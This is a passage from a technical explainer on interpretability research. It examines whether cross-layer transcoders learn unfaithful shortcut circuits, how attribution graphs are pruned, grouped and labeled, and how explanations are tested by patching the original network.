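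Olah thinks a perfect match would be undesirable for a real language model. Suppose a network in superposition spreads one concept over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When the concept appears, all ten neurons are active and contribute to the Jacobian. Olah expects one strong response, for the concept itself, and nine weak ones for whatever else those neurons help to represent. The weak responses are real, but they are a side effect of concepts sharing neurons. A transcoder that reproduced them would bring back the mixing of concepts it was supposed to remove.

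This makes it hard to say how well the Jacobians ought to match in practice. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the match for a public per-layer transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3, where 1 would mean they are the same up to scale. Almost all the agreement came from features that closely copy a single neuron. The remaining features, taken together, had a similarity of only about 0.05.

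Superposition could explain why the total is well below 1, but it is a less convincing explanation for 0.05, because features that separated the concepts correctly should still capture the strong responses. If a feature reflects how the layer works, a second training run should usually find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. At a width of one million features, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and about half of these were copies of neurons.

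Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested a transcoder on a language model whose correct sparse decomposition was already known. They trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on any token. Each layer's output was therefore already the kind of sparse sum that a transcoder is trained to find. They then trained a transcoder on one of these layers. It had 8,192 features, with 8 active at a time, so it could have copied the layer exactly.

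The transcoder's reconstruction error was just 1%, but it was not a near-perfect copy of the layer. Korznikov and colleagues matched each neuron's output vector with the most similar output vector among the transcoder's features, and the average cosine similarity was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. Random vectors would score about 0.24, so the transcoder recovered much of the structure, and more than a sparse autoencoder, which scored 0.465. Rare neurons may explain part of the gap between the low error and the imperfect match, because they count as much as common ones in the average similarity but contribute little to the error.

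### A two-step circuit in one step

A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent how a model reaches its output, because its features can write to later layers and so bypass a layer's computation entirely. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a network with hand-set weights.

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

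$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

Neuron $e$ outputs 1 when $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and $f$ outputs 1 when $b$ is true and $a$ is false, so $e + f$ is 1 exactly when $a$ XOR $b$ holds. Neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The four outputs add up to 2 only if both XORs hold, in which case $i$ is 1, and otherwise $i$ is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

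The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and PLTs for comparison. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The PLT's second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and were active only when the whole expression was true, which matches the real mechanism. The CLT never activated any feature in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer:

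| Features | When they are active | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| Four, one for each true case | on the input combinations that make the expression true | the first layer's outputs and the final output |
| Four others | when one of the XORs is false | corrections that cancel the corresponding outputs |

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had learned a lookup table, in which one feature was active on inputs that make the expression true and two or three features were active on the other inputs.

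One layer is enough for this. The feature $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ is 1 when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four features like this cover every case in which the expression is true, without computing either XOR.

The attribution graph would therefore show the inputs leading directly to the answer. On the input just mentioned, $e$ and $g$ are both 1, so $i$ is 1. Deleting $e$ between the layers drops $i$ to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 in the original network. But the CLT's second-layer output doesn't depend on $e$, so the CLT predicts no change.

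The researchers use this kind of test to distinguish two situations that look alike in a CLT graph. In cross-layer superposition, which CLTs were meant to capture, several layers add to the same feature in parallel, so cutting the connection between them does little harm and it is reasonable to merge their contributions into one feature. In a multi-step circuit, a later layer depends on what an earlier layer computed, so cutting the connection breaks the result, as it does here. Another sign of a multi-step circuit is that the earlier layer writes in a different direction from the later one.

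In an online discussion of the work, one reader argued that a difference in steps matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. It is easy to find such inputs for which the simplified lookup table predicts wrongly. With $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network gives $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, while the four lookup features are all 0.

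One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs. Two programs might multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. This disagreement matters little in practice if "predictions" includes the effects of interventions. Changing an intermediate result would affect the two programs differently, and researchers who use circuits to decide which features to change need to predict such effects correctly.

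### Why sparsity favors shortcuts

The CLT's training loss favors accurate reconstruction and few active features. It has no term for following the same steps as the original model, so a CLT that takes a shortcut can still achieve a low loss.

Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. The sparsity penalty from the March 2025 paper joins a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and uses its length, which is

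$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{9} = 3$$

Nine separate features with the same activation, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total sparsity penalty of 9 before the tanh is applied, three times the shortcut's penalty. The tanh can widen this gap because it limits the penalty on each feature to 1. If all the features are active enough to reach that limit, the penalty is 1 for the shortcut and 9 for the nine separate features. In a TopK transcoder, which limits the number of active features, the shortcut counts as one feature towards the limit and the alternative counts as nine.

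The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent a CLT from learning a large lookup table, because it applies to active features and not to the size of the dictionary. A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to approximate the same computation, but a lookup table with thousands of entries can still use only one at a time. In the toy network, a true input activates three of the original neurons but only one CLT feature.

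The toy network has 16 possible inputs, so the table is tiny. The researchers acknowledge that tables may be impractical for a language model's far more varied inputs, and a CLT might then have to represent the intermediate steps. But a partial table for common phrases would still reduce the number of active features, for the same reason that Olah's transcoder learned a feature for $p$.

### Features by layer in real models

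If CLTs take shortcuts in real language models, their early layers should have more active features than their late ones. The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs for GPT-2 small on the same 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of roughly 12 to 15 active per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. The PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers trained all the PLTs jointly, as one does with a CLT, so joint training doesn't explain the difference.

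The results are more mixed in a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. When Zhuo and colleagues let training distribute the active features over its layers, the middle layers received the most, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16 against an average of 10. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of active features in a layer had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard the layer was to reconstruct. So most of the distribution reflects reconstruction difficulty rather than a preference for early layers.

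The two ends of the network do fit the shortcut explanation. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Many late layers lost features even though an equal allocation had left about 25% of their variance unexplained, so they were not especially easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that features from earlier layers partly reconstruct the late layers' outputs. A CLT with JumpReLU had a similar but more uneven distribution, which ranged from 1.35 to 28.5 features per layer and also peaked in layer 16. The extreme concentration in the first layer of GPT-2's CLT may therefore be specific to that model or to how the researchers trained it.

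*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also compares attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B built with an existing CLT and with the public Gemma Scope PLTs. The researchers added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token from each layer's features. They report using 60 prompts in one place and 45 in another. The total grew steadily from layer to layer with the PLTs, while nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT.

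Part of this difference follows from how CLTs work. The calculation assigns a feature's contribution to the layer where the feature reads, even if it wrote the relevant vector twenty layers later. When a CLT merges a feature that persists through the network, the feature's contribution moves to an early layer, just as it does when the CLT skips a step. The researchers acknowledge that a feature persisting from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between.

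Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and measured how much of each feature's output went to later layers. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any neuron in the layer where it read, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that the network really computes over several layers would also match no single neuron closely, so this result is ambiguous too.

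### Two explanations of a memorized license

The clearest disagreement between PLTs and CLTs comes from a prompt that many language models have memorized. The MIT license, a short text attached to a great deal of free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with a probability close to 100%, and the two kinds of transcoder explain this very differently:

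| | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Features for "sell" and related words | present in late layers | present |
| Features for lists of present-tense verbs | present in late layers | the researchers found none |
| Where these features get their input | abstract features for "and/or" and for software licenses, verbs in the list, and some words specific to the license | mostly features in the first two layers, which encode single tokens or are always active |
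| What the graph suggests | general grammar, with a memorized correction | pure memorization |

In the PLT graph, one group of features favors any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling", while another favors present-tense verbs in general. Together they select "sell". Some direct connections from words in the license may carry the memorized part. The CLT graph also includes a feature that is active on exactly the commas in the license's list of verbs, which looks like memorization.

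It would be acceptable for a CLT to omit the verb features if they were part of a mechanism specific to this license. To test whether they were, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the other prompts.

They then steered the features with a strength of −0.7, and the model's prediction changed from "sell" to "selling". They also invented a license that partly resembles the MIT license. The same features were active on it, and steering them changed the predictions from the present tense to words such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

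These results show that the features respond to something more general than the MIT license and that their directions affect verb forms in the original network. They are weaker evidence that the network predicts "sell" in two parts. Pushing activations along a direction can change a verb's form even if the network doesn't normally rely on that direction for this prediction. A more direct test would remove the features' contribution, without pushing in the opposite direction, and measure how far the probability of "sell" falls.

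Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the PLTs may be the ones that are wrong. The model could have memorized the passage in its early layers, and the PLTs, which need features in every layer, could have added steps that the model doesn't take. The researchers acknowledge this. They also mention that CLTs do poorly on memorized sequences, and they cannot explain why, given that a lookup table should handle these sequences most easily.

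One reader thought the example showed only that this CLT had missed one middle-layer feature. The researchers answered that the sparsity penalty encourages CLTs to miss middle-layer features. The example fits their theory, but one prompt can't show how often CLTs miss such features.

The difference between the two explanations matters for predicting the model's behavior. If the model has only memorized the license, changing a few words might completely disrupt its predictions. But if it partly relies on general grammar, it should still favor a present-tense verb, as it did with the invented license.

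### Comparisons with known mechanisms

Researchers can compare what a CLT finds with a mechanism that others have already worked out. Goodfire did this for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 Small should complete with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and favor years after it.

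Goodfire's CLT also found sensible features. The one with the most influence on the prediction "18" is active before larger years in lists of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. But its effect on the output hardly reflects a comparison with the starting year, because it favors large numbers whatever that year is. It supports "62" even when the war began in 1790. Another feature, which contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, favors predictions from about 10 to 30 and suppresses larger ones.

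The CLT divides up the task differently, but these results don't establish that the overall mechanism is different. A feature adds its activation times a fixed vector, so changing the starting year can strengthen or weaken its effect but can't change which predictions it favors. Comparing years therefore takes several features that are active for different starting years, and the same is true of neurons. Goodfire also chose its features using a single prompt with the year 1711, while the earlier study combined many prompts.

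In their review comparing attribution graphs to execution traces, Lindsey and colleagues describe evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition show lookup-table features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and nothing like a helix. The review suggests that transcoders "shatter" geometric structures because training rewards them for preserving information but not the shape in which the network stores it.

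Some of these lookup tables are unavoidable, though. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature's pre-activation is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Writing $h(x, y)$ for the pre-activation on $x + y$, this means

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. If a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its totals on both problems are positive. Its totals on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same amount, because those problems use the same numbers in the same positions, so at least one of them must be positive too. The feature would then also be active on a problem whose answer isn't 5. No such feature can therefore recognize a sum in one step, and an intermediate step has to handle particular combinations of numbers. This applies to the model's own neurons as well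 as to the CLT.

Olah distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness and its simplicity. The CLT's explanation of the XOR network is simple but false. The graphs of addition may instead be accurate but harder to understand than necessary, since many separate features could be describing one smooth shape, much as many short straight lines can approximate a circle.

### Copenhagen and Denmark

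Despite these risks, CLTs can make a graph easier to read by removing repeated steps that add little information. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With PLTs, the graph contained a path of length seven in which every feature represented Copenhagen and activated the next. With a CLT, this path collapsed into features in layer 1.

Merging also makes a graph less fragile, because a single CLT feature has no intermediate links that could be missing. If one of the PLTs lacks a Copenhagen feature, the chain breaks there and the researcher can't trace it further back.

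But besides repetition, the PLT graph contained a loop. The Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this loop. If the original network has it, the CLT is unfaithful on this prompt, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. One way to check would be to suppress the Denmark direction in a middle layer of the original network. If the loop is real, activity in the Copenhagen direction should weaken in later layers.

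The usual scores don't show which kind of transcoder is more faithful. On the prompt about patent examiners, the CLT graph had a much higher replacement score than the PLT graph, but their completeness scores were almost equal, so the nodes in the two graphs depended on errors to a similar degree. Much of the gap in replacement score probably comes from the CLT's shorter paths, which pass through fewer error nodes. Skipping a computation that the model actually performs also shortens paths, so a CLT can get a higher replacement score by being less faithful.

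Lindsey and colleagues also compared many variants on GPT-2. At the same sparsity, CLTs generally had better replacement scores than PLTs, though not dramatically better, even with the same number of parameters. Adding a linear connection to each PLT, which lets a feature's effects carry over into later layers, reduced the reconstruction error but did not raise the replacement score. For a researcher who cares about intermediate steps, the modest advantage of CLTs may not be worth the risk of losing some of those steps.

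### Attempts to prevent shortcuts

The most promising fix, according to the work on the XOR network, is a penalty that would add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, so that a feature writing to nine layers would get a penalty of 9 instead of 3. A reader who had tried something similar while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. The change also made the constant inside the tanh harder to set, because the decoder vectors varied more in length.

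This informal trial measured the distribution of features rather than faithfulness, but the tanh gives a reason to expect little from the fix. Once a feature's penalty is close to the limit of 1, raising the value inside the tanh from 3 to 9 barely changes it, so the shortcut is still penalized about as much as one ordinary feature.

Another proposal is to discourage large differences between layers in the number of active features. The version of TopK that gives every layer the same number is an extreme form of this. Zhuo and colleagues found that it raised unexplained variance by about half a percentage point and lowered the average replacement score by 0.04, compared with letting training determine the allocation. These losses seem small, but Zhuo and colleagues didn't test whether the equal allocation was more faithful. Early features could still write to every later layer. Requiring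 the same number everywhere might also produce features with no real role in layers that do little.

A stricter option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. For a network with 80 layers, a limit of five would leave about 400 sets of decoder vectors instead of about 3,200, so training would also take much less compute. The long shortcuts in the Gemma graphs would become impossible, but a feature could still skip a step within its five layers, and a chain of features could skip several.

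Tying the features to the original layer during training may be more effective. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a PLT's encoder vectors to the directions of real neurons instead of random ones. After training, 92% of the features still resembled a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Its Jacobian was also closer to the MLP layer's. This supports Olah's idea that better-matching slopes are achievable in real models, though only for single layers.

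In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic describe an alternative to transcoders, a replacement layer built from a small number of active linear maps. They call the work preliminary and many of its results incomplete.

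## What is lost when a graph is pruned, grouped and labeled

Even if a transcoder had no errors and followed the network's own steps, a researcher would still have to make its graph readable. A full graph can have millions of edges, while the published account may have fewer than ten boxes. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) examined 15 hand-annotated graphs and found an average of 6.6 labeled groups per graph, which together contained about 34 features.

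### Pruning by influence

The pruning program ranks nodes by their influence on the output. It uses the same matrix $B$ as the replacement and completeness scores, which scales the edges, ignores their signs and adds up paths of every length. With $p_o$ for the probability of output token $o$, the influence score of node $s$ is

$$I_s = \sum_o p_o\, B_{o,s}$$

The program keeps the highest-scoring nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its scaled weight by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total edge score. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically leaves only about one in 500 edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to make the graphs small enough to interpret.

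Ignoring the signs can make the program remove the wrong features. Suppose only twelve features affect an output node, all directly. Two of them have edges of +4 and −4, and the other ten have edges of +0.2 each. The edges sum to 2, all from the ten small ones. But the absolute values sum to 10, so each large edge gets an influence of 0.4 and each small one gets 0.02. A threshold of 80% keeps the two features that cancel each other out and removes the ten that produce the result.

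The score also doesn't show whether a feature promotes or opposes the answer. The surviving edges keep their signs, so a reader can still see whether each step is positive or negative, but has to work out the net effect of several paths by hand.

Influence is still a reasonable guide to importance. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the effect. They compared only sizes because influence has no sign, so the correlation doesn't measure how often the graph gets the direction of an effect right.

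When they score a pruned graph, the nodes they removed count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the completeness score fell as follows:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes causes a loss of only 0.04, while removing the next 82 causes a loss of 0.13. At the default setting, 30% of the input to the important nodes comes from error nodes or nodes the program has removed.

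Pruning a graph works better than relying only on a sparser transcoder to make it smaller. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues got the best results for a given final size by training a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as they wanted in the end, then pruning the rest.

### From the pruned graph to the diagram

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers draw a simplified diagram of the parts they find most noteworthy. Ameisen and colleagues intentionally did not measure how sufficient their diagrams are. They often leave out necessary but boring features, such as those for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt, and a low score would partly reflect this choice.

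That is a fair reason, but without a score, a reader can't distinguish a diagram that omits only background from one that omits a second mechanism. What counts as boring also depends on the question. The math features, for example, matter to someone who wants to know why the model treated "36+59=" as a sum at all.

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, measured the loss for five prompts, using an automated method to select and group features in graphs for Gemma-2-2B. On average, completeness fell from 0.90 in the full graph to 0.83 in the selected part, and the replacement score fell from 0.70 to 0.54. So almost half of the influence on the output ran through error nodes or omitted features. The selected part for a Michael Jordan prompt had 39 features, close to the average of 34 in the hand-annotated graphs, so hand-drawn diagrams may lose a similar amount.

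### Features that stayed inactive

An attribution graph shows only active features. An inactive feature contributes nothing to later nodes, so leaving it out doesn't affect the sums. But another feature may have suppressed it, and that suppression may be the main reason for the output.

Ameisen and colleagues found an example when they studied hallucination in Haiku. In this model, features for known names and for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher therefore needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

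Suppose such a feature has a threshold of 1 and gets +5 from the form of the question and −6 from a feature for a famous name. Its pre-activation is −1, so it stays inactive and has no node in the graph. The graph therefore also omits the −6 edge. The feature for the famous name may still be in the graph because of its other effects, but its most important effect is missing.

A researcher who already suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph and trace its inputs. Finding such a feature is harder, because nearly all of the dictionary's millions of features are inactive on any given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as Michael Jordan and one with an unknown name such as "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. A "can't answer" feature missing from the Jordan graph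 can appear in the Batkin graph.

Paired prompts work only if the researcher picks the right contrast. If both prompts suppress a feature, the comparison won't reveal it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time and seeing which inactive ones switch on, so the researcher wouldn't have to guess the contrast. But this would miss a feature that two others suppress if either alone is enough to keep it inactive.

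Another idea is to look for suppression in the transcoder's fixed weights, which include connections between inactive features. The difficulty is that among millions of features, many pairs have large weights but are never active together, so their connection has no effect. To filter out this interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how strongly the two are active together:

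$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

If feature $i$ always switches off feature $j$, the product $a_i a_j$ is always zero, and so is the filtered weight. The filter therefore removes the most effective suppression along with the interference. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues list how to identify important suppressive edges as an open question.

### Labels that are wrong or too broad

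To label a feature, researchers read passages in which it is active and look at which output tokens it promotes and which other features it connects to. They can rarely check the label against every possible input.

Two-digit addition is an exception, because there are only 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity on all of them and found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

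This mistake is easy to make because the sum does end in 5 whenever the feature responds to such a problem. To notice it, a researcher needs a problem such as 32 + 43, whose sum also ends in 5 but which doesn't activate the feature. A display of activating passages doesn't include such cases. With the wrong label, the explanation also presents an intermediate lookup step as the finished result.

The researchers also had trouble distinguishing features that estimate a number's size with different precision. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs just because those inputs were common in the text. The researchers expect these problems to be worse for features related to refusal, where there may be dozens of gradations and nobody can list all the relevant inputs.

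A label can also be correct but too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because each represents a particular kind of context in which "during" comes next. A researcher who labels one of these features "say 'during'" would wrongly expect it to be active whenever the model is about to say "during".

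Sometimes a specific feature takes over cases from a general one, which can leave the general feature covering "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The label "U.S. cities" would then be wrong for those two cities, which are among the first a reader is likely to try.

Text examples can also draw attention to the token where a feature is active and away from what caused the activity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this locality bias in *ADAG*. They sampled neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, traced their activity back to the input, and found that the eight preceding tokens explained it well only in the first three layers. Transcoder features read from the same residual stream as neurons, so the result probably applies to them too.

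Arora and colleagues also compared human and automatic descriptions of eight groups of neurons that help the model name state capitals. A language model predicted each group's behavior from its description, and the score was the correlation between these predictions and the measured behavior:

| What the description has to predict | Human | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Which input tokens drive the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
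| Which output tokens the group promotes or suppresses | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The automatic method has an advantage because it generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the best score. But it has the same advantage when describing inputs, where the automatic and human labels were almost equal. On this small sample, the human labels described what activates a group better than they described what the group does.

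### Grouping features into supernodes

Because features are so specific, a graph often has several that play almost the same role. In the graph for the "National Digital Analytics Group" prompt, three features are active on "Digital" that respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word's first letter, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Treating them as one supernode makes the graph easier to read and loses little on this prompt.

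Other groupings depend more on judgment. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges, depending on the mechanism they want to describe. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and leave it to readers to judge whether the groups make sense. The reasoning can become circular, because a researcher who expects two steps can sort the features into two groups and get a diagram with two steps.

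The arrows between supernodes are averages. For each feature in the target group, a program adds up the share of its input that comes from the source group. It then averages these shares over the target group, with more weight on features that get more of their input from outside the target group. If one of two equally weighted features gets 60% of its input from the source group and the other gets none, the arrow has a weight of 0.3, even though neither feature gets 30% of its input from that group.

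A group is especially misleading if its members have opposite effects. Arora and colleagues applied three standard clustering algorithms to neurons from the capitals task. In 10% to 23% of the pairs within a cluster, the two neurons had opposite effects on all the output tokens considered. Their own method, which they designed to avoid such pairs, reduced the share to nearly zero.

### What automatic grouping measures

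Ameisen and colleagues tried to form supernodes automatically from decoder vectors or the graph's connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Birardi instead groups features by how they behave on new prompts. A language model suggests concepts related to the original prompt, and the method creates short probe prompts about them. A program records where each feature is active on these probes, and fixed rules then sort the features by role, such as representing a word or concept, linking related words, or promoting a particular next token.

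On the Michael Jordan prompt, Birardi compared the resulting groups with two simpler ways of grouping the same 39 features:

| | Probe prompting | Clustering by cosine similarity | Clustering by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the token with peak activity | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Similarity of activation patterns | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |

Probe prompting does much better on both measures, but its rules already use the tokens where features peak, so part of the advantage comes from how the method is defined. The comparison also covers only one prompt. Completeness and replacement scores depend on which features are selected and not on how a researcher groups them, so they were nearly the same for all three methods and can't show whether a grouping is good.

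A later version of Birardi's paper adds a more demanding test, using prompts about cities in 49 other states. It suppressed the features for the original state and amplified features from the Dallas graph to make the model say "Austin". This worked for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with 22 features that a person had selected and grouped. It never worked when the group labels of those 22 features were shuffled. The labels determined which features to amplify together, so both groupings must contain information about the features' roles. Amplifying the 100 most influential features worked for only 6 states, but this was done without the same search over combinations of groups.

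A simpler approach is to have a language model read the feature descriptions and sort them into groups. Patel and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini for about 5 to 60 cents per graph, whereas a person may need one to two hours. To test the groups, they gave a language model a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and asked it to pick the one that belonged to the group. It chose correctly 81% to 93% of the time for the automatic groups, 67% for the human ones and 22% for random ones. The method also found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

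Patel and colleagues applied the method to about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 resulting groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism, and most were named after digits or symbols. Yet the groups in a sample of 20 of these graphs scored 87% on the same test. The test measures whether the features in a group belong together, so a group of features for the digit 4 can pass without revealing anything about how the model adds.

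Grouping also discards features that survived pruning. The capitals graphs had about 45 features each after heavy pruning, and GPT-5 mini placed 60% of them in groups. It was instructed to leave out most features for grammar and sentence structure. Leaving them out makes the graph easier to read, but some of them may be necessary for the output.

### Errors of the replacement model and errors of its reader

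Ameisen and colleagues treat the gap between a feature's label and what it represents as a major source of error, separate from reconstruction error. Either can occur without the other. The "6 + 9" feature was mislabeled at first, but interventions on the addition circuit largely agreed with the graph. A researcher could correctly label Olah's datapoint feature as recognizing one particular input, even though the original network has no such feature.

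The two kinds of error therefore need different tests. To test a label, a researcher can write new inputs, predict from the label which ones will activate the feature, and check. A label can pass this test even if the original network doesn't do what the label describes. To find that out, the researcher has to change the original network.

A better transcoder would reduce only the replacement model's errors. A larger dictionary reconstructs the MLP outputs more accurately, but its features tend to be more specific, as the "during" test showed, so the reader may have more of them to label and group. A smaller dictionary has more general features but captures less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is probably a hierarchical dictionary, which could contain both a general "say 'during'" feature and its more specific variants.

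## Testing the explanation by intervening on the original network

An attribution graph can be used to predict what would happen if part of the network changed. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the logit of some word. If the original network works this way, turning A down should weaken B, then C, and make the word less likely. Researchers test this by turning A down in the original network, which still has its own MLP layers, and comparing the effects with the predictions.

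The original network has no unit called A, so the transcoder still supplies the vectors. To turn A down, a researcher subtracts some of what A writes from the outputs of the original MLP layers. To see how C responded, they multiply the altered residual stream by C's encoder vector. The original network computes everything in between, except for anything the researcher holds fixed.

### Choosing the layers

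A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, which makes it hard to change the feature's effect by the right amount. Suppose a feature writes one unit to layer 2 and one to layer 3, and in the original network layer 3 produces its unit in response to the unit at layer 2. A researcher who adds one unit at each layer as the network runs will get two units at layer 3, because layer 3 also responds to the unit added at layer 2.

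Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with a method they call constrained patching. They record the MLP outputs $y^\ell$ from an ordinary run, choose a range of layers, and compute a new output for each layer $\ell$ in the range:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\, a_s\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

Here $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $M$ is the factor that multiplies it. Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to −1 reverses that contribution, which is twice as large a change. The network then runs with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these new values, and the layers after the range compute their outputs as usual.

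The range matters because the layers inside it can't respond to the change. If the range ends early, the test relies on later layers to reproduce whatever the feature would have written to them. If it ends late, the features that should pass the effect on may be inside the range, where they have no influence. For the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features for saying "A", "DA" and "DAG", in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as they moved the end of the range towards the last layer. Even if a graph is correct, the same change can have a large or small effect depending on the range.

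Another method, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range after the change, so a feature in layer 1 can affect one in layer 2, which can affect one in layer 3. At the end of the range, the researcher puts the recalculated residual stream back into the original network. This captures more of the feature's effect, but the transcoder computes every response inside the range, so those responses are not evidence about the original network. Errors can also build up because the method repeatedly converts activations into features and back. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges. The circuit-tracer library offers both and uses iterative patching by default.

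Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching to test whether Gemma-2-2B identifies the state before naming its capital. Given "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model's top answer was "Austin", with a probability of 44%. They multiplied the features for Texas by −4. They also used a prompt about Oakland to find features for California, and set these to ten times their original values. They applied the changes in layers 16 to 21, which is late enough for all the features involved to have an effect. The top answer became "Sacramento", at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%.

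The fall in "Austin" is more informative than the appearance of "Sacramento". A strong push in a direction that represents California might produce "Sacramento" even in a network that normally goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing Texas would be less likely to lower "Austin" in such a network.

### Suppressing a digit in 36+59

Addition allows a sharper test because the graph of Haiku's answer to "36+59=" contains separate paths. One handles the final digits, others estimate the size of the answer, and they combine near the output to give 95.

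Ameisen and colleagues reversed each group of features in turn and measured all the later groups:

| Features reversed | Effect on the final-digit path | Effect on the size path | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ends in 6" | strongly suppressed | mostly intact | 98 |
| "ends in 9" | strongly suppressed | mostly intact | 91 |
| approximate size of the inputs | left alone | suppressed | not given as a single number |

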